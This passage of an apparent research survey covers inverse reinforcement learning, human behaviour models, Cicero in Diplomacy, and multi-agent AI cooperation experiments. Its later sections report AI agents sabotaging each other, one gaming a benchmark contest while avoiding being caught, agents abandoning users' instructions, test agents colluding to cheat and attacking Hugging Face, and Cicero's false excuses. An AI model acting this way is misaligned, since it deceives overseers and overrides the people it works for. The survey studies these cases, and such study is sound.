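Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how accurate such assumptions have to be. They score the difference between the inferred reward and the true one on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. Two unrelated rewards score about 0.5. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world, the score is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

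To see why, suppose a person walks home by way of a shop and values this route 1 point more than going straight home. Now add a bonus of 900 for entering the shop and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty counts for 900 when the person decides whether to enter, so the two changes cancel out. An observer who assumes 0.90 cannot tell the altered reward from the original. But with a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts for 910, and the altered reward makes the detour 9 points worse than going straight home.

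Errors about the world have a similar effect. On ice, a person who steps right might land directly to the right or on either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. One reward could give 1 for each of these landings, and another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an observer who thinks the ground is icy cannot tell them apart. On dry ground, where people land where they intend, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

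A wrong value of β is harmless by this measure, because doubling β changes behaviour in the same way as doubling every reward, and doubling the rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A wrong β did matter in the soup example, because the assistant had seen only one action and had to judge how much to trust it.

These are worst-case results, and a single misleading reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. The one in the shop example includes a bonus 900 times as large as what the person cares about. Skalse and Abate note that excluding such rewards might help, as long as the true reward stays in the set. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game was restricted in this way, since every possible goal was a house and every correct block was worth 1. The theorems therefore show that a nearly accurate model is not enough to make its conclusions trustworthy, but not that inference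 will usually fail. Skalse and Abate also point out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

### Narrowing the possibilities

An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes two ways to improve a model of human behaviour. Researchers can add details such as known biases by hand, but they may leave out important ones. They can also learn the model from data, but this runs into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe unless something limits the kinds of mistake people can make.

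Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest setting the limit at resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. An observer who assumes this can recognise someone's goal even when their plan fails because they did not think far enough ahead. The assumption also makes it implausible that someone always picks the worst action, since finding it takes as much thought as finding the best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assumption may avoid the problem of unidentifiable preferences. If so, it works because it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, though they are less hopeful about this one and expect it to be extremely difficult to apply.

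Evidence about how a person reasons could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could see whether Alice based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which goal she had, but they would first have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob.

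Asking Alice what she prefers is easier. Her answer is also behaviour, and an observer with no assumptions could dismiss it as a habit. But the assumption that people mostly mean what they say is much weaker than a full theory of how they plan. It can still mislead, since even the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

An assistant needs more than uncertainty about what a person wants. If it gives equal probability to a reward and its exact opposite, every action has an expected value of zero, so it has no reason to wait for instructions rather than do something else. Correcting it does not help, because the correction fits both rewards equally well. The assistants that learned from corrections in the building game could do so because they had learned in training how a person with a given goal tends to act. Even an accurate assumption about how people act can leave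 two goals hard to tell apart, as Lazarski and Fisac found with their inference ceiling, unless the person acts to make their goal clear.

### When the assistant and the person see different things

People's behaviour also depends on what they can see, which an assistant can sometimes control. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the person's reward but may see more or less of the world than the person does.

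In one example, an assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. It can turn on a log that shows the person the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does not run it and gets 0. With the log, the person runs it only if the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward an assistant for hiding its errors.

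However, even an assistant whose goals exactly match the person's sometimes does best by hiding information. Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the reward but give the person more information. They find three reasons for such an assistant to interfere.

One is to pass on what the assistant knows. A person must choose from a list of available versions of a program, without knowing which ones work with their other software. The assistant knows, but can only remove entries from the list. If two of five versions would work, a random choice from the full list succeeds 40 percent of the time, while a choice from just those two always succeeds. A person who knows what the assistant is doing learns more from the shorter list. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere in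 this way if it can send the person messages freely, or if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. They add that real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone must choose between two computers that both lack a graphics processor, and the assistant wants to learn, for future use, whether they would prefer a computer that has one. It could make one of the computers appear to have a graphics processor and see which the person picks. This produces better evidence by misleading the person about their options. The assistant doesn't need to do this if it and the person can talk to each other.

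The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. A full manual identifies the right setting and gives its value, while a summary only identifies the right setting. Under the exp(βQ) model with β = 1, a person with the manual gets 3.86 on average and a person with the summary gets 3.93. This result is only as reliable as the model's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. A person with the manual knows when the right setting is worth only 1, and so chooses wrongly more often in that case than a person with the summary.

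Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, with the person and the assistant each having different information about the products' quality. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid every product but one, and so made the choice itself. As the person became more rational, hiding products became a worse strategy, because it also kept the person from using their own information. An assistant that underestimates someone's rationality, β, may therefore take decisions away from them, even if it has inferred their goals correctly. The study had no human participants, so it shows when such incentives exist but not how often they would matter.

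### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an assistant should simply try to satisfy preferences, even if it could infer them perfectly. Zhi-Xuan also led the work on CLIPS, which infers goals from words and actions, so they are not rejecting inference itself.

They argue first that preferences are incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to say which is better, without thinking the two equally good. If the two seemed equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, but it may not. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal.

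Preferences also change. When they change because someone has learned new facts, an assistant can aim for what that person would want if better informed. But preferences also change when people grow into a new way of life or adapt to a bad situation, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. An assistant that serves whatever a person currently wants may also have an incentive to change what they want.

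Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen even if the assistant thinks manipulated preferences probably do not count. Suppose the best the assistant can do for a person's present goal is worth 50. It could instead persuade them to want something easier, which would be worth 100 if the new preference counts and 49 if only the old one does. Persuading them has the higher expected value if the assistant thinks the new preference has more than about a 2 percent chance of counting.

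Finally, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing. Someone who takes the train instead of a plane may care about the climate or be afraid of flying. We can't infer from this choice alone whether they would be happy to drive, because that depends on the reason. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with AI also shapes preferences. If alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

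These objections are weakest for small, well-defined tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually weigh their values against each other when they buy groceries or plan a trip, and that a reward function can then be good enough. Most successful experiments on inferring goals, including those with houses, keys and flights, use tasks like these. They are good evidence that inference works for such tasks, but little evidence about whether it would work for an assistant that advises someone for years.

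### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that general assistants should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would help the person deciding whether to emigrate to understand the options, without pretending to know which is better. It would let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and could refuse to harm others. It would still have to learn what each user wants, but this would be only part of its job.

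Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already do something like this when they train chatbots on human feedback. The raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they personally want it, so their judgements are evidence about a standard the company has chosen.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, go further and question whether alignment is a useful idea. They think it assumes that the members of a society share some deep objective and disagree only because of misunderstanding. In their view, societies hold together even though people want different things, because they have ways to resolve and prevent conflict. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which varies with the situation and is often arbitrary. Among strangers it consists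 of norms, which they define as behaviour that a community encourages through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. Norms can be explicit, like laws, or hard to put into words, like how close to stand to someone in conversation.

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. In 2016, AI safety researchers thought this was difficult because someone would have to write a reward function that captured common sense. A language model can already recognise that a phone probably belongs to someone, so a designer can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would. It is more likely to fail by departing from that role, for instance when a user tricks it into ignoring its instructions.

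The example is convincing for ordinary cases, but a robot that followed a janitor's norms would do the wrong thing in the home of someone who collects sweet wrappers. To avoid this, it would have to notice that the person is unusual, which again means inferring what they want.

The two proposals also differ in where the norms come from. Leibo and colleagues mostly describe what communities actually approve of, and acknowledge that a sense of appropriateness can sustain bad behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that the people affected would agree to, which gives a basis for rejecting oppressive norms. But those standards are harder to learn by observing a community.

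### Norms have to be learned too

An assistant learns norms from what people do, say and approve of, so it has to separate a standard from people's failures to apply it. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the same kind of problem in separating a reward from a planner. If a rater approves of a flattering answer, the standard may allow flattery, or the flattery may have fooled the rater. If nobody objects when a manager interrupts people, interrupting may be acceptable, or the staff may be afraid to complain.

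Norms have some advantages over private preferences. Many people apply the same norm, so one person's mistakes matter less. People also write norms down, argue about them and explain their judgements, whereas a private preference may show only in a few choices. This evidence helps most with explicit norms, and less when nobody can put a norm into words or a whole community makes the same mistake.

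Imitation avoids the problem in a different way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer trying to identify which parts of behaviour are mistakes. A model that only predicts what a competent janitor would do needs to learn the janitor's policy, not the reward behind it. But it will also copy the janitor's mistakes, and it has less data to draw on in situations no janitor has faced. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers infer rewards because they want machines that can outperform people and handle new environments.

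### What evidence would decide

Predicting behaviour better cannot show whether an inferred preference is correct, because a reward and its opposite can predict the same behaviour. Experimenters can know the correct answer if they assign participants' goals, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. Future experiments could then make participants err in systematic ways, for example by giving them false information or too little time, and test whether an assistant still infers the assigned goal. Success across many kinds of error would suggest that modest assumptions about psychology are enough to infer preferences. If each new kind of error required a new assumption, Skalse and Abate's results would look like a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

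To compare the targets, researchers would need studies that last months and involve choices that can change what people want, such as a career or a place to live. One group could use an assistant that tries to satisfy their inferred preferences, a second could use one that follows the norms of a good adviser, and a control group could use neither. Satisfaction would be a poor measure, since a manipulative assistant could score well on it. Better measures would be whether each group's preferences drifted towards things that are easy to provide, and whether participants still approved of their choices after learning how the assistant had influenced them. If the assistant that follows norms did better on both measures, that would support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. But if it did better only after learning a great deal about each user, inferring preferences would still be most of the work of building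 it.

When a person's earlier and later preferences conflict and neither is better informed, no experiment can determine which should count. Someone has to make that choice before an assistant can infer anything from it.

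## Do models of human behaviour hold up with real people?

An assistant that learns in simulation practises with a human model, a program that predicts how a person will act. If the model is wrong, the assistant learns to help a simulated person who behaves differently from real people. Designers build these models in roughly three ways. They can assume that people maximise a reward, train a network to imitate recorded play, or let a program plan ahead while keeping its behaviour close to that of the imitation network.

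### Planning that stays close to imitation

Reward maximisers tend to play too well, and in ways people don't. Imitation has a different weakness. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess networks that learned from millions of online games. The networks that imitate weak players play slightly better than those players, because individual blunders average out. But the network that imitates strong players plays worse than they do, apparently because it copies their moves without the thinking ahead that produced them.

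The method that Jacob and colleagues proposed, piKL, adds planning to the imitation. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty, λ D(π‖τ), where τ is the imitated policy and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a. The parameter λ sets the strength of the pull towards imitation. Suppose people choose one move 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time, but the rarer move is worth 1 more. With λ = 10, piKL predicts the rarer move 22 percent of the time, so it hardly departs from the imitation. With λ = 1 the figure is 40 percent, with λ = 0.5 it is 65 percent, and with λ = 0.1 it is nearly 100 percent. A move that people never make keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. If τ gives every action the same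 probability, piKL reduces to the exp(βQ) model from the soup example, with β = 1/λ.

When several people move at once, the value of each player's move depends on what the others do. The algorithm therefore predicts everyone's policy, recalculates the values, updates the predictions and repeats. Jacob and colleagues prove that this process settles into an equilibrium in which each player does as well as they can given the others' policies, after subtracting the penalty for unusual play.

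Adding search of this kind to the strongest Maia network raised its accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 percent when predicting moves by players at the level it had imitated. The gain in strength was much larger, and in both chess and Go the combination could win more than 85 percent of its games against the imitation model alone. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, search with one setting of λ predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of λ values to represent players of different skill, then trains an agent to work with all of them.

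### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models before choosing one to train AssistanceZero, their house-building assistant. They recorded five people building 18 houses, nine alone and nine with an experienced player's help. Two models maximised reward without using these recordings. Three imitated the players, one each for the solo games, the assisted games and both together, and another three combined these imitation models with piKL. The table shows the two reward maximisers and the imitation and piKL models trained on all the games. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is high when a model gave a low probability to what people did.

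| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward maximisers predicted people badly and built far too fast. Imitation predicted the next action best but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that its small errors accumulated, because each mistake leads to a situation a little less like the recordings, where the next mistake is more likely. The piKL model was slightly less accurate than imitation on single actions but came close to people's pace over a whole game. That seems a good trade-off for training an assistant. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of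 the eight models and tested it with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants overall.

Models with a memory of the game also predicted people better than models given only the current state, possibly because memory lets a model infer how skilled a particular player is. The usual definition of an assistance game leaves out skill, since the person's policy can depend only on the state and the goal.

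Real people built with only one of the eight resulting assistants, the one trained with the piKL model in the table. That assistant succeeded, so the model was good enough for that task, but the test didn't measure how much worse an assistant trained with pure imitation would have done with the same people.

### Cicero

Diplomacy is a harder test because people bargain, make promises and break them. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. They exchange private messages before each turn and then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit often needs another player's support to advance, and nothing enforces a promise to give it. Self-play alone is not enough in this game. One program that was superhuman in a two-player version did badly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect.

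In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combines imitation, reinforcement learning, equilibrium search and a language model.

Cicero first predicts the other players' moves. A network trained on human games estimates what Cicero and another player would do, based on the board and their conversation. Cicero then uses the piKL algorithm to adjust this estimate towards moves that would benefit the player making them. Cicero never explicitly classifies a message as a lie. A promise changes its prediction, but has less effect if the player would gain by breaking it.

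In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees and asks France to pull back its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will retreat, and withdraws the fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 percent chance of an attack and keeps its defences. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate two territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make France too vulnerable.

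Cicero then chooses its own orders as a best response to these predictions, giving less weight to imitating humans than it does when predicting other players. Its estimates of a position's value come from self-play, in which piKL kept its moves close to those humans make.

Once Cicero has a plan, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the messages. The plan contains Cicero's intended orders and the orders it aims to get the recipient to play, which are the best for Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to choose. To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues needed to know what players had intended when they wrote nearly 13 million messages in old games. They inferred these intentions with another network, trained on data from players who seemed to be telling the truth. In an expert review, 93 percent of the messages written from a plan matched it, compared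 with 76 percent for a model given neither the plan nor the board. Filters then removed most nonsense, many messages that contradicted the plan, and those that would hurt Cicero by giving too much away. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

Cicero averaged a score of 25.8 percent over 40 games against 82 people, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. Nobody told the players when a game included a machine, and only one said afterwards that they had suspected it. Bakhtin and colleagues think the five-minute negotiation rounds helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

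Cicero is described as largely honest, but its honesty had limits. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that it would stop writing to a player it planned to betray. Every honest message would have revealed the attack, so the filter rejected them all. If it planned to keep working with someone it had annoyed, it often apologised for not having seen their message in time, and players frequently accepted this excuse. Writing messages from planned moves made Cicero mostly truthful about what it would do next, but did not prevent false excuses about what it had done.

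### Strategy or persuasion?

Cicero's score does not show how much its messages contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games of Diplomacy. Three copies in each game could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, which was indistinguishable from no effect. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

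Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. This time the people knew a machine was taking part, but not which players it controlled. Cicero won 20 of the games. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people for their planned orders before each round of talks, and counted a suggestion as successful if the player switched to the suggested move. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for people's suggestions to each other.

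People also suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other, and they lied to it more often. They judged 14.4 percent of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They marked about 5.3 percent of their own messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2.0 percent of their messages to each other (45 messages). Yet by an automatic count, Cicero broke its commitments to people less often than people broke theirs, though the count is rough because only about half of the cases it flagged were real.

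Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins by strategy and has not mastered communication. The evidence for its strategic strength is strong, but its weakness in communication is harder to separate from the setting. Cicero was usually winning, which gave the other players a reason to resist and deceive it, and they were on the lookout for a machine. By the end of a game they could identify it fairly reliably, especially if they had met it before. Cicero may therefore have been unpersuasive partly because of what people thought of it. Another possible reason is that it accounted only for a message's effect on the current turn and not on relationships over the rest of the game, a limit that Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge.

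### Diplomacy since Cicero

Later programs have needed much less specialised training. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, using piKL to calculate the training targets. The model beat Cicero in the version of the game without messages, using an estimated 1.5 percent as much training data as Cicero.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary language models can negotiate and play the full game without fine-tuning. Larger models generally scored higher. One result suggests that talking can restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored another model, Kimi-K2, when players couldn't send messages, but most of this lead disappeared when they could. o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues think it may have become reluctant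 to take territory from its allies.

They also asked models to win over hostile players. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason or fairness, and a fake administrator's command shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest argument. But the models were always trying to persuade Mistral-Small, a small model from 2025. People would presumably ignore the fake command, so this is a good example of how a simulated partner can mislead researchers about what works on people.

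Language models also negotiate in a different style from people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages into eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. In human games, players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres, though players in strong positions may have had more to talk about. Fine-tuning on human games brought the models' mix of tactics closer to people's. The models' results against other programs are little evidence of how they would do with people, and the difference in style is only one reason for this.

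### When people know the partner is a machine

Imitation and piKL learn from games in which people mostly played other people. If people treat machines differently, more of the same data will not correct the models.

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) tested a learning algorithm called S# with people in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, people and S# often failed to cooperate, as did pairs of people. When the players could exchange simple proposals, threats and reactions, S# cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other. The players did not know whether their partner was human.

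In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told some of them the truth about which it was and others the opposite. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought they were human. Disclosure removed this advantage, and repeated play with a cooperative bot did not restore it. Since the bot followed the same method in both cases, the difference must come from what people believed about it. A designer could preserve cooperation by keeping people from knowing that they are dealing with a machine, as Meta did with Cicero.

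Across nine experiments in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021), people were less willing to return cooperation from an AI partner than from a human one, and exploited the AI more. Distrust does not fit these results, because people expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 more than cooperating does. A sense of fairness or guilt may outweigh that gain when the partner is a person, but apparently does so less often when it is a machine.

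The effect does not appear in every country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues found that participants in the United States again exploited AI partners more than human ones, while participants in Japan treated the two about equally. A model of human behaviour trained on data from one country may therefore give an agent wrong predictions in another.

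People can also expect more of a machine than of a person. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier highlights a paid laboratory experiment with a guessing game in which the winner is the player closest to a fraction of the average guess, such as two-thirds. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, everyone picks zero. Participants chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against people, and more of them picked zero. According to the study's title, this is because people expect both rationality and cooperation from the models.

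These findings matter less for an assistant that shares its user's goal, since the user gains nothing by exploiting it. They matter a great deal in mixed-motive problems, where an agent trained on games between people may rely on goodwill that people don't extend to machines. Such an agent is safer if it reciprocates than if it cooperates unconditionally. Recording how people play with machines they know to be machines would help, but such data are still scarce. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that research on teams of people and AI often relies on surveys, rule-based programs, or a hidden person pretending to be the machine. The data may also become outdated quickly as people get used to AI partners.

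### Attitudes to risk and loss

Even the Q in piKL's formula may misrepresent how people value outcomes, because it treats a loss of 1 as cancelling a gain of 1. In prospect theory, developed by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates such players with the standard parameter values, so a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88. In the theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities.

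Loss aversion can make cooperation harder even when everyone wants it. In the earlier stag hunt, a player who maximises expected payoff needs to be about 55 percent sure that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same. For a player with these attitudes and a reference point of 0, the loss of 1.2 from hunting stag alone feels like 2.64, and the threshold rises to about 73 percent, leaving aside the distortion of probabilities. A machine that ignored loss aversion would predict that a partner who is 65 percent sure of its cooperation will hunt stag, and could end up hunting alone.

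In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, loss aversion changes nothing, because defection still dominates. Waldner and colleagues simulated the game with the payoffs used here, each lowered by 3, and nearly all combinations of human-like and ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. In one exception, which they could not explain, a human-like learner that judged its payoffs against its opponent's cooperated about 10 percent of the time. No people took part, and they present the model as a way to compare preferences, without claiming that it predicts behaviour. The model's steady defection is a reason for caution, since real people often cooperate in repeated dilemmas. Loss aversion alone does not account for the fairness and guilt that seem to matter in the experiments with real partners.

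Language models have learned from a great deal of human behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using them to simulate chatbot users. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) gives a reason to check such simulations carefully. It compared 216 people with several leading language models in the same bargaining games. The two groups achieved similar total gains, but the language models made more conservative offers. A simulation can therefore match people's overall results and still predict their next move poorly.

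## Do capable agents cooperate by disposition or only under the right rules?

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, predicts that cooperation will come from training. Developers often coordinate several copies of a model by writing out each copy's role in advance. Epoch AI expects these instructions to disappear, much as users no longer have to tell a model to think step by step. With enough computing power and trial and error, models should learn to divide up work and settle conflicts themselves. The group is less sure about agents from different companies with competing interests.

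The opposing view is based on the competitive disadvantage that Tewolde and colleagues describe for prosocial agents. If training and competition favour whatever brings the most reward, they will gradually eliminate good dispositions, and rules will have to make cooperation advantageous.

Whether capable agents cooperate depends largely on what their training rewards. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's score if training counts only its own payoff, but raises it if training counts the pair's combined payoff. A company has good reason to reward the combined payoff when its own agents will work together, but less reason when they will deal with a competitor's agents.

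### Working towards the same result

Agents often fail to work together even when they have nothing to gain from exploiting each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies of the software and could message each other at any time. A pair succeeded only if its changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

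The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but this did not significantly raise their success rate. The messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the changes clashed 29 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent otherwise. But agents that had agreed on where to edit often hadn't agreed on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures closely. In 42 percent, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check. The other 26 percent were failures to communicate.

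Both sides can use these results. The models date from 2025, and better ones may keep track of a partner's plans more reliably. But the agents also lacked a rule that let them see each other's code, so neither could check whether the other had kept its promises. Khatua and colleagues recommend both training that rewards coordination and simple ways to check promises.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that newer models coordinate better. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few because they conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because the agents stayed out of each other's files. Only groups running Sonnet 5, the newest model in this experiment, both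 shared files and merged their work. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, but the results support Epoch AI's prediction.

Another experiment tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information of its own that should have led the group to choose the other. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 runs. Groups of other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups struggled with sharing information and taking it seriously.

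Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, and good intentions alone will not fix this. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a project the same name. In another experiment, agents could coordinate only through a shared system for running jobs, and they flooded it by checking it 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A queue would probably have helped more than good intentions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic expects agents with different makers and histories to vary more.

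### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic also tested how agents behave when their instructions happen to conflict. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours at a time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other.

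In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the agents never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many of these, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

This is strong evidence that a newer model can resolve a conflict without imposed rules. But agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, which would be too late if the damage were permanent. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not follow automatically from intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. The three agents were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand each other.

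In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented their own rule, a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended the conflict without an outside enforcer, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them.

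### Agents that gave up their own success

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and worked together to try to cheat the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI allowed METR, a research organisation, to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that risked or gave up their own tasks to obtain information for the others.

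The investigators noticed no free-riding, and explicit trades were rare. Agents mostly shared what they found, even when it did not help with their own tasks. This looks like a disposition to cooperate strong enough to override self-interest.

But some of the agents thought they had little left to lose. They had seen the answer to their task in a way that they expected the scoring system to penalise. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrificing itself was therefore rational. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 2 percent chance of passing, and thinks that an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected successes to gain the group 3. It would run the experiment even if it cared less than 1 percent as much about each other agent's success as about its own. (The agents were wrong about the scoring,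 so some may have given up a better chance than they realised.)

Pressure from others also influenced some agents. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run but agreed after others urged it to. Another wrote, "We should obey collective." In contrast, an agent that still expected to pass dropped an experiment minutes before submitting its work because the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its own task.

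The group also developed rules that let agents put a hold on shared work or veto a plan, and some agents began signing their messages to prevent impersonation. The rules worked unevenly. One agent waited after a colleague went silent, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, then went ahead.

Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction was important, as it may have made them defer to their peers. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University: the agents may have given in to pressure because developers train models to be agreeable, imitated the self-sacrifice in human writing, or learned from training that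 rewarded the group's success. Which explanation is right matters because an agent that simply gives in to pressure would also make sacrifices for an exploiter.

### Concern for others or self-interest?

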